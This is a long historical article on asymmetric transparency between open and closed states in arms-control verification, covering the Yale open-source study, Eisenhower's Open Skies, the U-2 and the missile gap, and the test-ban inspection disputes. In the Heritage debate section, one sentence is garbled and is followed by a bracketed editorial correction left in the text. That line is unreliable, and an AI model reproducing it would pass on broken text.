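# Asymmetric transparency between open and closed societies in monitoring technology programs

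## What asymmetric transparency is and why it matters for agreements

Asymmetric transparency means that, before any inspection takes place, one party to a rivalry or an agreement can learn far more about the other than the other can learn about it. It typically arises between a state whose press, legislature and markets publish a great deal about its weapons and technology and a state that can keep that information secret. The imbalance complicated four decades of arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union, and by late 2026 it had become an issue again in discussions between the United States and China about limits on artificial intelligence.

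During the Cold War, a Soviet analyst in Washington could study the American military through the defense secretary's annual report, the president's budget documents, printed congressional hearings, daily newspapers, and trade magazines whose advertisements described new weapons. Krass (1985) lists these public sources in *The politics of verification*, part of a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, and describes military information as almost wholly missing from open Soviet sources.

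In 1951 the CIA's estimates office wanted to know how strong the Kremlin thought America was, so it paid a group of Yale academics to find out what anyone could learn from print. *The Yale Report*, an internal essay Kent wrote in the early 1970s, describes the results. The team, which included members of the classics and English departments, had about ten weeks and no access to secrets. It produced 627 pages that gave the locations of 251 army units and correctly identified the Navy's first air wing able to deliver an atomic bomb, a fact the Navy had classified as secret. After a quick look at the conclusions, Kent guessed that the team's work was about 90 percent correct. By contrast, when American and British intelligence pooled what they had on Soviet biological and chemical weapons in 1948, the result amounted to a single sentence saying that they knew virtually nothing.

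### Open, closed and in between

An open society here means a state whose press, courts, legislature, markets and scientists reveal much about its programs that the government has not chosen to release. A closed society is a state that can keep most such information from outsiders and its own public. Openness is a matter of degree, and a country can be more open about some subjects than others.

The United States, an open society, kept the size of its early nuclear arsenal from its own citizens for four decades. The physicist on the Yale team estimated the 1951 stockpile at between 600 and 2,400 bombs and favored a figure of about 1,500. The true number was 438 (U.S. Department of Energy, 1993). The government released its figures for the years before 1962 only in December 1993, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). Kent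 thought that Soviet analysts, who had more expertise and could use two public documents that the Yale physicist had overlooked, had very probably worked the figure out. The documents were a Canadian report on a Soviet spy ring, which gave the power levels of the reactors making plutonium, and the Atomic Energy Commission's reports to Congress. Outside estimates later became more accurate. When the Obama administration disclosed a stockpile of 5,113 warheads as of September 2009, the Federation of American Scientists' estimate was off by 87, according to Kristensen in *United States Discloses Size of Nuclear Weapons Stockpile*.

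Monitoring means collecting information about what another party is doing, and verification means using that information to judge whether the party is keeping an agreement. Verification takes more than knowing what weapons a rival has. Governments monitor with national technical means, which are their own satellites, radars, seismometers and other remote sensors. They can also negotiate for data exchanges, in which each side formally declares what it has and where, and for on-site inspections, in which foreign or international inspectors visit the places the agreement covers.

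A Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, shows how much monitoring and verification can differ. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, and this one stood some 465 miles from the nearest border. American intelligence monitoring missed it for about 18 months because nobody had thought to look there. After finding it, Washington still had to judge the radar's purpose and whether its location broke the treaty, and then decide how to respond, which took years of argument.

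### How an open society discloses

Legislatures probably reveal the most. American defense officials testify on the record about money, plans and delays, then review the transcript before it is printed. According to Kent, they usually cut only a little. If an official passed over a failure, the opposing party would raise it on the floor. The printed record leaves out closed sessions, and TIME's *Soviet Spying on Capitol Hill* reported that KGB officers in Washington concentrated on the committees that heard secret testimony.

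The Yale team took most of its material from official and semi-official releases and rather less from newspapers. Yet President Truman, briefed on the work, told reporters that newspapers and "slick magazines" had revealed 95 percent of the country's secret information. Journalists also help foreign readers by inferring missing information from what has already been published. But Krass warns that much of what they print is inaccurate, speculative or politically inspired, and that there is more of it than any diligent researcher can handle.

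Companies disclose information to attract customers and investors. Cold War contractors advertised the accuracy and reliability of their devices in military journals, sometimes in more detail than the rules allowed. Firms with publicly traded shares must also file accounts, which show revenue, capital spending and major risks. These filings are good evidence of scale, but they seldom show what a product can do or what a particular factory is making in a given month. Privately held firms file much less.

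Scientific papers show which principles work and who is working on them. In 1945 the American government published the Smyth report, an official account of the atomic bomb project, largely because it expected the scientists to talk anyway and preferred to decide for itself what to keep secret. A shorter official report on biological weapons followed in January 1946, and Kent thought the reason was the same. Papers are a poor guide to quantities and to the engineering needed to turn a principle into a working weapon.

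Courts put documents and sworn testimony on the public record, but a government can protect a secret by not going to court. The United States never prosecuted Theodore Hall, a physicist suspected of passing atomic secrets to Moscow. Former intelligence officials told The Moscow Times that a trial would have exposed the decoding of Soviet cables (*US Files Reveal Extent of Soviet Infiltration*). Moscow already knew about the decoding from its agent Kim Philby, so the secrecy mostly kept the American public from learning about it.

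Leaks are the remaining channel. Some are deliberate policy. Kent recalls a cabinet officer announcing a secret estimate of Soviet missile numbers at an open forum so that Moscow would hear it. Whistleblowers, who disclose wrongdoing without permission, are more relevant to a treaty because they can reveal what every official channel omits. A government that decides to cheat needs engineers, accountants and guards, and in an open society any of them may go to a reporter or a senator. But no one can rely on a whistleblower coming forward, and the absence of a leak is weak evidence that the government is complying.

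Some subjects, including communications systems, intelligence sources, troop movements and war plans, stayed largely closed throughout. Intentions were also hard to judge. The CIA had commissioned a companion study of how Moscow might read American intentions, but it disappointed Kent so much that the agency filed it without circulating it.

### Handicap or weapon

Some writers have argued that openness is a handicap in arms control. *The Faces of Verification* (Perry, 1977) quotes with approval the journalist John Newhouse, who called the position of a closed society competing with an open one "a major advantage". The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, published a fuller version of the argument in August 1987, as an American-Soviet agreement on intermediate-range missiles came near. *The Verification Issue* (1987), which the foundation lists under Thomas Dewey's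 name and which Derek Leebaert prepared, makes one claim about information and another about enforcement. The first is that Moscow could learn most of what it needed from American media, public debate and congressional hearings, while Washington had no such assurance about a secretive state with a record of violations. The second is that an open and adversarial political system would force the American government to keep its word, while nothing inside the Soviet Union would do the same. On this view, even a treaty with identical obligations would bind the United States more tightly than the Soviet Union.

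The enforcement claim seems to me-free evidence hard to dismiss.

[Correction: the one-sentence paragraph above is garbled and should be deleted; the text continues here.]

The enforcement claim is hard to dismiss, but the information claim is weaker, because Moscow did not learn everything it wanted to know from American openness. During the SALT II talks of the 1970s, Soviet negotiators worried about cruise missiles, which can carry nuclear or conventional warheads and look the same in satellite images either way. Congressional testimony had not settled their concern. Krass reports that they offered a real concession, a limited ban on encrypting missile-test signals, in return for a total ban on cruise missiles. The handicap argument has nonetheless lasted, and a 2026 version applies it to AI.

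The opposite view, that openness is a strength, goes back to the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who had advised on the wartime bomb project. In *Open Letter to the United Nations*, Bohr (1950) argued that states could avoid an arms race prepared in secret only if each could see what the others were doing, and that only full mutual openness would guarantee common security. In 1948 he had urged the American government to offer openness first. He reasoned that the world would change if Moscow accepted, and that a refusal would amount to admitting a lack of confidence in its own cause. Bohr acknowledged in the letter that opening up would demand more of some countries than of others. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, later wrote in The New York Review of Books that Bohr understood how far an open world was out of character for the Soviet Union. A Soviet physics journal first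 printed the letter in Russian in October 1985, according to Suvorov (1985), in *On the publication of Niels Bohr's "Open Letter to the United Nations"*.

Bohr wanted openness on both sides. Arthur Kantrowitz, an engineer who had run a large research laboratory, went further in *The Weapon of Openness* (1989), arguing that a democracy gains from openness even when its rival stays closed. He defined openness as public access to the information that public decisions require, and granted that it also helps adversaries. The "weapon" is the democracy's gain minus its adversaries', and it comes from correcting mistakes. Any organization can fix an error that embarrasses nobody, but fixing one that powerful people cherish takes outside critics, which a secret project lacks. Over time, secrecy also shelters waste and corruption. Kantrowitz allowed that secrecy works in wartime and for short periods,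 while people still have the habits they learned in the open.

Kantrowitz's essay gives few examples. *Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness*, a sympathetic reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that private companies routinely develop products in secret without the failures Kantrowitz predicts. A commenter there adds that the National Security Agency has worked in secret for decades without obvious decay. Even if Kantrowitz is right that openness helps a democracy build better technology over a long rivalry, the democracy could still be worse than its rival at telling whether the other side is keeping a treaty, which is what the Heritage argument is about.

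### What access costs

Using inspections to correct the imbalance involves a transparency-security trade-off: access good enough to reveal cheating may also reveal secrets useful to a rival. An inspector who confirms that a shed holds no banned missile also learns where the shed is and how soldiers guard it. The inspecting side can use the same photographs to check compliance and to aim weapons. An agreement needs a level of access that satisfies the inspecting side and that the inspected side can accept, and for some weapons there may be no such level. Political scientists have since modeled this problem formally.

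Asymmetric transparency makes equal inspection rights unequal in effect. Inspectors in a closed society see things no newspaper has printed, so they learn more from each visit and the host loses more secrecy. Newhouse thought the Soviets resisted inspection partly because they had little to gain from visiting a country that concealed so little. Open societies also have secrets to protect. When a senator suggested that Americans might not want communists in their defense plants, the former CIA director William Colby agreed that Lockheed would not enjoy having Soviet colonels walk through its secret workshops. A government that publicizes a violation may also, as Perry notes, expose the intelligence method that found it.

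### Two political systems and one word, "adequate"

How much checking is enough depends partly on who has to be satisfied. Krass traces the American and Soviet answers to June 1946, when the two governments presented, five days apart, rival plans for abolishing nuclear weapons. The American plan required a working control system before any American disarmament. The Soviet plan called for a ban first and left the methods of control for later. Americans saw a promise without control as an empty gesture, while Soviet officials saw control without disarmament as espionage. In a later tally, 20 of 22 American verification proposals included some intrusive measure, compared with 6 of 9 Soviet ones. Krass cautions that both governments sometimes made proposals they knew the other would reject.

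Domestic politics widened the gap between the two standards. In Moscow, a small and fairly uniform group of leaders had to be convinced, and they could look at the intelligence and decide to take a risk. An American president needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, and opponents of a treaty had allies in the press and the bureaucracy. During the SALT II hearings, Senators Henry Jackson, John Glenn and Howard Baker focused on the loss of American listening posts in Iran, which together with Soviet encryption threatened to make parts of the treaty impossible to verify. Krass considered this political difference a greater obstacle than the shortage of open Soviet sources. Krass saw collecting intelligence on a closed state as a technical problem that American agencies were managing.

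The 1972 convention banning biological weapons complicates that judgment. It had almost no verification, but the American arms control agency defended it in 1976, arguing that such weapons were of doubtful use and that cheating would hardly affect the military balance. Within a decade, Washington's idea of an acceptable risk had changed, and Vice President George Bush was criticizing the same text for lacking effective verification. But the gap in information was also real. In 1992, Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the Soviet Union had run an offensive biological weapons program in breach of the convention.

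## Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal of 1955

The 1946 dispute over whether control or disarmament should come first was still unresolved in July 1955, when the leaders of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France met in Geneva. On the afternoon of 21 July, the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, asked for ceilings on the great powers' armed forces and a promise by the four governments not to use nuclear weapons first. President Eisenhower replied by proposing that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other "a complete blueprint" of their military establishments, and that each let the other photograph its territory from the air and take the pictures home to study. Neither would have to give up any weapons. The State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Geneva Conference* prints the full speech.

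Eisenhower had a technical reason for starting with inspection. He told the conference that nobody had found a sure way to verify that a country had eliminated its nuclear weapons, or an accounting method that would reveal its true military spending. Aerial photography had the more modest purpose of making it hard to prepare a massive surprise attack unseen.

Eisenhower got the idea from a panel of experts that Nelson Rockefeller, a special assistant to the president, had gathered at the Marine base in Quantico, Virginia, in June 1955. According to Boulden's *Open Skies* (1990), Max Millikan of MIT suggested mutual aerial inspection after hearing it discussed at an arms control session in Cambridge. The panel thought that America's military lead might erode within five years, and it wanted to find out whether Moscow was serious about disarmament. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles hesitated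 almost to the end. Eisenhower and his advisers agreed on the plan in Geneva on the evening of 20 July, and kept it from the British, the French and most of their own delegation.

In late August, the United States gave a United Nations disarmament subcommittee an outline of how the plan would work. The two countries would simultaneously exchange similar kinds of information, listing the strength, command structure and location of their major units, along with their military plants and installations. Observers on the ground would check this information. Each country would fly its own reconnaissance aircraft, with a representative of the host country on board. The outline also included a Soviet idea from May 1955 to set up observation posts at key points to watch for troop movements.

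### What each side stood to learn

The terms were formally identical for both countries. But Eisenhower's son John, who was with him in Geneva, later said that the plan would have given Washington information about the Soviet Union that Moscow could already get about America "from the phone book" (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with John Eisenhower*, 1986).

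American photographic coverage of the Soviet Union was patchy because Soviet defenses shot down planes that flew far past the border, and camera balloons drifted with the wind. By contrast, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Open Skies vs. Closed Doors* (1956) says that anyone could photograph 99 percent of the United States from a hired private plane, and assumes that the Russians had already done so.

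Soviet officials had acquired such material mostly by buying it openly. The FBI's *Expose of Soviet Espionage* (1960) lists the purchases. In the autumn of 1953, two Soviet officials traveling in Missouri and Texas obtained aerial maps of the areas around Dallas, Tulsa and Fort Worth, including a naval air station, an Army airfield and an Air Force base. In May 1954, three others ordered $80 worth of aerial photographs from a shop in Los Angeles. A government agency sold the Soviet air attaché's office pilots' handbooks with diagrams of the principal airfields. The FBI wrote its report just after the Soviet Union had caught an American spy plane, and wanted to show that Moscow had long enjoyed the same benefits, so its conclusions call for some caution, but the individual purchases are specific enough to be credible.

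Moscow could not buy every aerial photograph it wanted. In May 1954 Leonid Pivnev, a Soviet assistant air attaché, asked a Washington photographer to rent a plane and photograph New York at a particular scale, because no such pictures were on sale. The United States expelled him. In January 1955, six months before Eisenhower offered Moscow all the pictures it wanted, the State Department barred Soviet citizens from obtaining aerial photographs except those in publications on general sale, a restriction comparable to those Americans faced in Russia. Soviet officials got around the ban by having Americans buy the photographs.

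Open Skies would therefore have given Moscow newer and more systematic coverage, and an official list to check its own guesses against. This had some value, because although the Yale academics had located army units from published sources, a general planning a war would want to know which of those locations were right. Washington had little such information about the Soviet Union, and the plan would have supplied it.

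The Soviet Union also had more to lose, because it had more secrecy to give up and the United States had the bombers and foreign bases to make use of whatever it found. The original offer covered only the two countries' own territory, which excluded those bases. Some Americans nevertheless thought their side was taking the greater risk. Senator William Knowland imagined hundreds of Soviet planes dropping nuclear bombs simultaneously during their "peaceful" flights. Dulles answered that the plan might need relatively few aircraft.

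### How Moscow refused

Chairman Bulganin was polite about the offer at the conference table, but at the buffet afterward Nikita Khrushchev, the Communist Party leader, told Eisenhower that he disagreed with Bulganin. Bohlen (1955), the American ambassador to Moscow, recorded the conversation in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* and called the Soviet reaction "100 percent negative". Khrushchev said that the flights would only let two intelligence services confirm the fragmentary information they already had, while arms stayed at their present level or grew. Eisenhower told Marshal Georgy Zhukov that he would have paid a great many rubles for good aerial photographs during the war. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed, but said that this was true of wartime.

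In his memoirs, which Boulden quotes, Eisenhower remembered Khrushchev calling the idea a bald espionage plot. Bohlen's note, made at the time, records a milder response, in which Khrushchev spoke of intelligence gathering by both sides and said he believed the president was sincere.

Bulganin replied publicly on 4 August in a speech to the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet legislature. He argued that aerial photography would achieve little because both countries were so vast that "one can conceal anything", and that the plan ignored forces stationed in other states. In a letter to Eisenhower on 19 September, he accepted an exchange of military information in principle, but wanted every state to report to an international control organization. He also wanted photography to cover other countries where either side had forces and installations.

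These objections were hard to reconcile. If a country could hide anything from a camera, extending the flights to more countries would hardly help, and the plan would be a poor way to spy. The complaint about bases was stronger, and Washington soon broadened the plan to include both sides' overseas bases. By winter, Soviet officials were calling the plan a menace that would help the American Air Force pick targets. This was their most serious objection, since the same pictures could be used both to detect preparations for an attack and to choose targets.

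The underlying dispute was whether flights or disarmament should come first. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, said in November that Moscow could consider aerial photography in the final stage of an agreement to reduce arms and ban atomic weapons. Since both governments had admitted that nobody could enforce such a ban, the final stage would never have come. In December the UN General Assembly backed further work on Open Skies by 56 votes to 7, with the Soviet bloc opposed. Bulganin dropped the word "final" in a letter to Eisenhower in February 1956, and a Soviet plan in March referred to a stage at which the parties might consider flights. That summer the Americans stopped insisting that flights come first, but by then Andrei Gromyko was calling the flights "notorious" at the UN.

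The Soviet leaders may have had a reason that they could not give in public. Khrushchev's son Sergei wrote in *The Day We Shot Down the U-2* that they were keeping secret the fact that they had nothing to hide. His father feared that the West might be tempted to strike if it learned how weak the Soviet Union was. In Geneva, Eisenhower had given Khrushchev a brochure whose photographs zoomed in from a whole city to a man reading a newspaper in his yard. The brochure convinced Khrushchev that American planes must never fly over Soviet territory.

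Soviet behavior that same month fits the son's recollection, though a memory recounted long afterward is not proof. At the Aviation Day display in July 1955, 29 long-range bombers flew past the reviewing stand in three flights, although later estimates put the number in service at only ten. *Soviet Strategic Deception, 1955-1981* (Mihalka, 1982) treats the display as part of a policy of exaggerating Soviet forces while they were weak. American photographs of the bomber bases would have ended this exaggeration.

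In April 1957 Moscow made its own offer to open Soviet territory east of about Lake Baikal, and a narrow strip on its western border, to aerial inspection in exchange for access to large parts of the United States and Europe. The N.Z. Press Association's *Open Sky Plan* reported a London newspaper's complaint that Soviet planes could have a good look at America while Western planes got half a look at Russia. The CIA's *Intelligence Appraisal of the Soviet Aerial Inspection Proposal of 26 April* (1957) was less dismissive. It judged the western strip nearly worthless but noted that Soviet bombers would probably need the eastern zone for an effective surprise attack on the continental United States. However, few bombers were permanently based there, and Moscow could move them in or out at short notice.

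### Sincere, a test or propaganda

The Quantico panel had conceived the offer as a test. If Moscow rejected intrusive inspection, the United States would know that a serious disarmament agreement was out of reach and could spend heavily to keep its lead. The test was poorly designed, because a government that wanted to disarm but feared exposing its weakness would give the same answer as one that planned to cheat.

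The proposal was certainly partly showmanship. Ten days before the offer, Rockefeller prepared a booklet for the president entitled "Psychological Strategy at Geneva". The State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation* (1955) records that Dulles objected to it. According to Boulden, the "drama" of aerial inspection, at no risk to the United States, was part of what finally won him over. *Eisenhower presents his Open Skies plan*, a later popular account, reports that Eisenhower conceded he had known Moscow would refuse.

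American conduct on arms cuts gave Moscow further grounds for suspicion. In 1952 Washington had proposed limiting the armed forces of the United States, the Soviet Union and China to between 1 and 1.5 million men each, and in May 1955 Moscow accepted. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Americans had made the proposal expecting a refusal. They then shelved it, and for a while their negotiator, Harold Stassen, would discuss almost nothing but Open Skies. British and French diplomats were uneasy because their voters wanted weapons cut. London's Daily Telegraph had said at the outset that Open Skies had "nothing to do with disarmament", in a comment reprinted in Time's *Ike's Proposal*.

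The best evidence that Eisenhower was sincere about Open Skies comes from a secret National Security Council meeting a week after the speech, where he had no public audience to impress. He told the council that he had offered to accept the Soviet inspection plan if Khrushchev would accept his. When Khrushchev talked of people who made proposals in order to have them rejected, Eisenhower had looked him in the eye and said, "Take me up on my proposal." The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) also records his suggestion that the United States accept some Soviet inspection ideas if necessary. Dulles, who had come to support the plan, warned his colleagues against treating it as a propaganda stunt. Stassen already had a task force working out the details.

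Eisenhower was probably sincere, though some of the people around him were also thinking about how a Soviet refusal would look. These motives were compatible because the offer required the United States to give up so little secrecy. Aerial photographs of the country were already on public sale, so Eisenhower could propose mutual photography in good faith while the Soviet leadership could still regard it as a bad bargain.

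### The U-2 and the missile gap

The United States went ahead with overflights without Soviet permission. At a reception in Moscow, Khrushchev told the visiting head of the US Air Force, General Nathan Twining, to stop sending intruders into Soviet airspace and promised to shoot them down, according to the CIA's *The U-2 Program*. Then, on 4 July 1956, a U-2, a spy plane built to fly above the reach of Soviet fighters and missiles, crossed the Soviet border for the first time. Khrushchev attended the American embassy's Independence Day party that day and did not mention the flight, although he already knew about it.

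Soviet radar detected the U-2, although CIA officials had expected it to go unnoticed. According to Sergei Khrushchev, his father Nikita's worst fear was that the plane might be carrying an atomic bomb, until the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev assured him that such a light plane could carry only a camera. Under Open Skies, a Soviet officer would have been on board. Nikita Khrushchev sent a protest note but hated complaining, because he thought it only drew attention to his powerlessness. Both governments kept quiet about the later flights, so the American public did not learn of them for nearly four years, even though the Soviet leadership knew.

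Eisenhower personally approved each U-2 operation after officers showed him the proposed route on a map. Each approval lasted a week. Francis Gary Powers took off on the last day of one approval, 1 May 1960, on what Sergei Khrushchev counted as the twenty-fourth U-2 mission over the Soviet Union. A missile exploded just behind his plane, he parachuted into captivity, and the summit planned for Paris that month collapsed. By then, the flights had given the United States part of what it had asked for in Geneva, while the Soviet Union had received nothing in exchange.

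But 24 flights could not cover a country as large as the Soviet Union. From the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union would soon lead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), a lead known as the "missile gap". The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) lists the agencies' 1960 forecasts. The Army and Navy expected 200 Soviet missiles on launchers in mid-1963, the CIA expected 400 and the Air Force 700. Their forecasts for mid-1961 appear below, beside two estimates made in 1961.

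| Date of estimate | Source of estimate | Soviet ICBMs in 1961 |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Army and Navy | 50 |
| 1960 | CIA | 150 |
| 1960 | Air Force | 200 |
| June 1961 | National intelligence estimate | 50–100 |
| September 1961 | National intelligence estimate | 10–25 launchers |

The June figure comes from the popular historian John D. Gresham. The September figure comes from the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), which attributes the sharp cut to "new information." Most of that information came from reconnaissance satellites, which had begun returning film in August 1960, and some came from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the West. The Air Force's forecast had been eight to twenty times too high.

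Soviet secrecy had let these numbers grow, to Moscow's disadvantage. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960 and asked Congress in March 1961 to speed up the Minuteman and Polaris missile programs, six months before the estimate fell. Gresham writes that Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, wanted to match the new American force to the Soviet one and had to rely on estimates to do it. Khrushchev had hidden his weakness to discourage an attack, but his secrecy helped bring on an American buildup that left him further behind.

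Secrecy was only part of the cause. The Air Force, which would operate the new land-based missiles, also produced the highest estimates, and the head of its bomber command wanted about 10,000 Minutemen. The United States eventually built about 1,000, long after it knew that it was ahead. The Soviet bluff may also have worked for a while by making American leaders more cautious during the years when the Soviet Union was most vulnerable.

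The Soviet Union soon had its own photographic satellites, called Zenit. Neither side used weapons against the other's satellites, and American Heritage describes the result as Open Skies without a formal agreement. The satellites gained legal protection only with the arms treaties of the 1970s. They gave Washington, without Soviet consent, much of what Khrushchev had refused in 1955.

### The treaty of 1992

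President George H. W. Bush revived Eisenhower's idea in 1989, extending it to all members of NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. Twenty-four countries signed the Open Skies Treaty in Helsinki on 24 March 1992, and it took effect in 2002. Because the treaty included the allies, it addressed much of Bulganin's complaint about forces in other countries.

The treaty addressed unequal access by requiring each member to accept a fixed number of flights a year and allowing it to make no more than that number itself. The United States had a quota of 42, as did Russia and Belarus together. Unarmed aircraft carried cameras, infrared scanners and radar, with limits on image resolution. Every signatory could obtain the recorded data, as FAS's *Open Skies* explains. This mattered most to countries without spy satellites, which could now study the same pictures as the United States and Russia.

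Equal access made Americans nervous about their own secrets. FAS warned that the flights might expose classified outdoor tests, and that a skilled analyst could work out a company's trade secrets from the layout of a plant or its cooling ponds. The Pentagon set up a system to alert such sites, starting with the 72 hours' notice given before a flight. FAS advised covering sensitive items or moving them indoors, which tends to support what Bulganin had said about concealment.

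As relations worsened after the Cold War, the United States complained that Russia was restricting Open Skies Treaty flights over Kaliningrad, its territory on the Baltic, and along part of the Georgian border. It also accused Russia of using the imagery to choose targets in America and Europe. Soviet officials had made the same charge against Eisenhower's plan in 1955. The United States withdrew in November 2020. Russia then asked the remaining members, most of them American allies, to guarantee that they would not pass pictures of its territory to Washington. It did not get the assurances it wanted and left in December 2021.

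## The dispute over test-ban inspections, 1958 to 1963

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on nuclear weapon tests in Geneva on 31 October 1958. A test ban required far less access to Soviet territory than Open Skies did. It needed some seismic stations and a few visits a year to the sites of tremors, but disagreement over those visits held up the talks for most of the next five years.

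All three governments stopped testing while they talked, but they could not check on each other equally well. In the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Seventh Meeting* (1962), Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, said that because Western societies were open, Moscow knew the two Western powers had not tested, while the West had only the Soviet Union's claim that it had not.

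By then the moratorium was over, because Moscow had announced without warning at the end of August 1961 that it would resume testing. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by the American research organization CNA, lists doubts about verification and domestic pressure to resume testing among the reasons for the breakdown. In *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (1966), Jacobson and Stein see the sudden reversal as an example of an advantage closed societies have, since they can plan a change of course in secret while open societies give ample notice. Their history of the talks draws on interviews with Eisenhower and most of the American scientists involved, but they name no Soviet participant among their interviewees.

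### Telling a test from an earthquake

A nuclear explosion in the air scatters radioactive debris that other countries can collect, but an explosion underground may leave little for outsiders to observe except a tremor. A seismometer can record the tremor without showing whether a bomb or an earthquake caused it. To find out, someone might have to visit the site and, if necessary, drill.

In the summer of 1958, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to assess how well a monitoring network could detect underground nuclear tests. *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament* (Clemens and Griffiths, 1965) summarizes their findings. A network of 160 to 170 posts on land and ten on ships would probably record underground explosions as small as one kiloton (equivalent to a thousand tons of TNT). But each year, between 20 and 100 tremors equivalent to five kilotons or more would remain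 unexplained.

Both governments accepted the report, but in January 1959 the Americans presented new data. Their underground tests in Nevada the previous autumn had produced weaker signals than the experts had assumed. An explosion of a given size therefore resembled a smaller earthquake than expected, and smaller earthquakes are much more common. An American panel then proposed better instruments, which would restore some of the lost ability to tell explosions from earthquakes.

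| Basis of estimate | Unexplained tremors a year, 5 kilotons and above | Unexplained tremors a year, 20 kilotons and above |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' network, August 1958 | 20–100 | not given |
| Same network with Nevada data, January 1959 | 1,500 | 60 |
| Improved network, April 1959 | 300 | 15 |

These figures cover earthquakes on land worldwide. Soviet experts replied that the Americans had used inferior instruments and had apparently misrepresented their findings. It must have looked to Moscow as if Washington was demanding more after the two sides had agreed on the facts.

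American scientists also calculated that a large underground cavity would muffle the signal of an explosion inside it. The effect was real, as Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative*, an article on arms control and AI, but its practical importance depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and the other traces a cheat would leave. Opponents of a ban assumed that muffling would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to do unnoticed. In talks on joint research in 1960, the Soviet scientists adamantly opposed experiments on muffling. Jacobson and Stein suspect that the Soviets did not want proof that some explosions would escape any control system.

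By 1962 new evidence suggested that underground tests would be easier to monitor than earlier findings had implied. Vela, an American research program on detecting tests, had found that the Soviet Union had far fewer shallow earthquakes than American scientists had estimated from records made in 1932 and 1936. The estimate for earthquakes of magnitude 4.75 and above, roughly equivalent to a 19-kiloton explosion in soft volcanic rock, fell from about 100 a year to 40. For magnitude 4.0 and above, or about two kilotons, it fell from 600 to 170. Stations in the United States had also picked up a French underground test in the Sahara that May, which suggested that distant instruments could detect tests better than expected.

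### From twenty inspections to seven

The Soviet Union made its first numerical offer in July 1960, proposing three inspections a year. The United States wanted about twenty, and later asked for between twelve and twenty. Dean explained how the United States calculated this range in a letter of February 1963, which the State Department holds as *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*. The United States would inspect one in every five unidentified events on Soviet territory. Soviet scientists had estimated that there were no more than 60 of these a year, which gave twelve inspections, while the highest American estimate was 100, which gave twenty.

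In November 1961 Moscow withdrew its consent to any inspections, arguing that national instruments were enough. Dean lowered the American request to between eight and ten in November 1962, and on 19 December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy offering two or three. In February 1963 William Foster, the director of the American arms control agency, told the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, that the United States would accept seven, but the two sides never got closer than that.

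American and Soviet negotiators had meanwhile made some progress on instruments. In January 1963 they met ten times in New York and Washington, with British diplomats joining partway through. The Soviet side provided a list of 73 seismic stations, and both sides discussed sites for "black boxes", sealed automatic recorders that would supplement the stations each country ran itself. But according to the US State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks, the Western representatives complained that their Soviet counterparts would not explain their views on how verification should work. The Soviet Union wanted to fix the number of inspections before settling the details, but the United States would not agree to a number until it knew what inspectors could do.

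The dispute repeated the 1946 argument about principle and control on a smaller scale. Semen Tsarapkin, one of the Soviet negotiators, once compared the American approach to quarreling over which mothballs to buy for a bearskin while the bear was still in the woods. Krass, who quotes the remark in the SIPRI study, adds that an American might have wanted to know whether the skin would keep before going hunting.

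### What a visit would have cost

By April 1963 the Western governments had set out in detail how an inspection would work. The inspecting side would have sixty days after a tremor to ask for a visit, and its team would normally have six weeks to finish. The team could search up to 500 square kilometers. The host would fly the team in on its own aircraft, choose the route and send along as many observers as there were inspectors. The Western side was also willing to let the host keep inspectors away from sensitive defense installations, provided there was a remedy if the host abused this right. Khrushchev had asked for Soviet aircraft and crews, screened windows and a ban on cameras.

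Seven such visits would have exposed at most 3,500 square kilometers a year, or about one part in six thousand of Soviet territory. A U-2 flight or a satellite was a much better way to find military secrets. In his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, which he released in January 1963, Kennedy promised to keep the inspections separate from the search for other information. He also admitted that he was not sure he fully understood why inspections gave Khrushchev such difficulty.

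The British physicist P. M. S. Blackett offered one explanation for Soviet resistance to inspections. The West had more missiles, and he believed the Soviet Union relied on hiding its own to make up the difference, so any control system that might reveal a missile site threatened its security. Jacobson and Stein note that many strategists disagreed and that satellites had already made the argument partly obsolete. They think the Soviet regime also valued secrecy for its own sake. If so, it had reason to refuse even a harmless visit, because accepting one would establish that foreigners could demand entry.

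The United States had less to lose from inspections, since a Soviet team examining a few hundred square kilometers of Nevada or California would have learned little that Moscow could not already buy. American secrets had more to do with how bombs were designed than with where things were. In July 1960 Washington even offered to share some of those designs. To show that explosions for seismic research were not disguised weapons tests, it proposed that the three powers pool outmoded bombs and let one another examine the insides. Congress would have had to change the law, and Soviet scientists would have seen designs that Washington kept from most of its allies. Moscow refused to contribute any bombs, saying that it planned no explosions, and the United States would not open its own unless the Soviet Union did the same.

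### What Washington would accept

Khrushchev surprised the Americans in his December letter by writing that Dean had told Kuznetsov two to four inspections a year would be enough. Kennedy replied that the only figure Dean had mentioned was eight to ten.

Dean's account supports Kennedy on the main point, but it also shows how a misunderstanding could have started. In late October 1962, Kuznetsov asked whether two or three inspections would be enough. Dean says he answered "emphatically no", but added that Moscow would find the Americans reasonable if it accepted inspection in principle. When they met on 7 November, Kuznetsov reminded Dean that he had spoken of a "small" number. Dean then said the number would be closer to eight or ten than to two or three.

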